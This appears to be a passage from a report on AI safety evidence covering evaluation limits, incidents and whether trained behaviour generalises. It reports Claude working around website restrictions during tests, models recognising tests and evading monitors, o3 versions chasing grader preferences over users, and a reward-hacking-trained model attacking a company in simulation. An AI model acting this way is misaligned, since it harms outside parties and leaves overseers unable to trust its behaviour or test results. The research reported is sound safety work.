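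Anthropic writes in its September assessment that building tests to find every serious failure before release is an unsolved problem. It expects this to get harder as models learn to recognise tests, evade monitors and do work too complicated to simulate. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal tests after Claude submitted real forms on websites and worked around their restrictions. The change protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use.

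Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that made the models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, and AISI intends to have METR review its own incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on the company's August risk report, so it is no substitute for an independent investigation of what happened.

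### Whether trained character carries over to new settings

Developers cannot test every situation, so they hope that a model trained to behave well in some situations will behave well in others. This depends partly on whether training taught the model to treat people well or only to get high scores.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. Because the researchers chose what the models believed, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation between what a model says and what it does.

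The result points to a risk in giving such a model a job, because the behavior of an AI delegate that has learned to please a grader will depend on what it thinks the grader wants, or on whether it thinks there is one. But Højmark and colleagues deliberately left out the safety training that o3 normally goes through, so the finding concerns the effects of reinforcement learning without that training.

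Anthropic has evidence that bad habits learned in training can also carry over to other situations. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, or getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task properly. In a simplified simulation, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did.

Good behaviour learned in one setting can also carry over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Giving advice is quite different from facing temptation, but the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas still fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on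 that test but not in separate audits.

The last finding means that a developer who saw only the test scores could not have told narrow training from training with a broader effect. A perfect score on the blackmail scenarios is therefore stronger evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere if the developer never trained it on anything similar.

Anthropic lost some of this benefit when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the practice a mistake. People often select candidates in the same way, preferring the one who gets things done.

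Anthropic later gave a wider range of such tasks to a copy of the model from midway through training. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The improvement is substantial, but the scores come from simulated tests.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research plans, not the result of a single experiment. It is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Nobody has yet shown that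 the better kinds still work when a model has real power and good reason to think it is not being checked.
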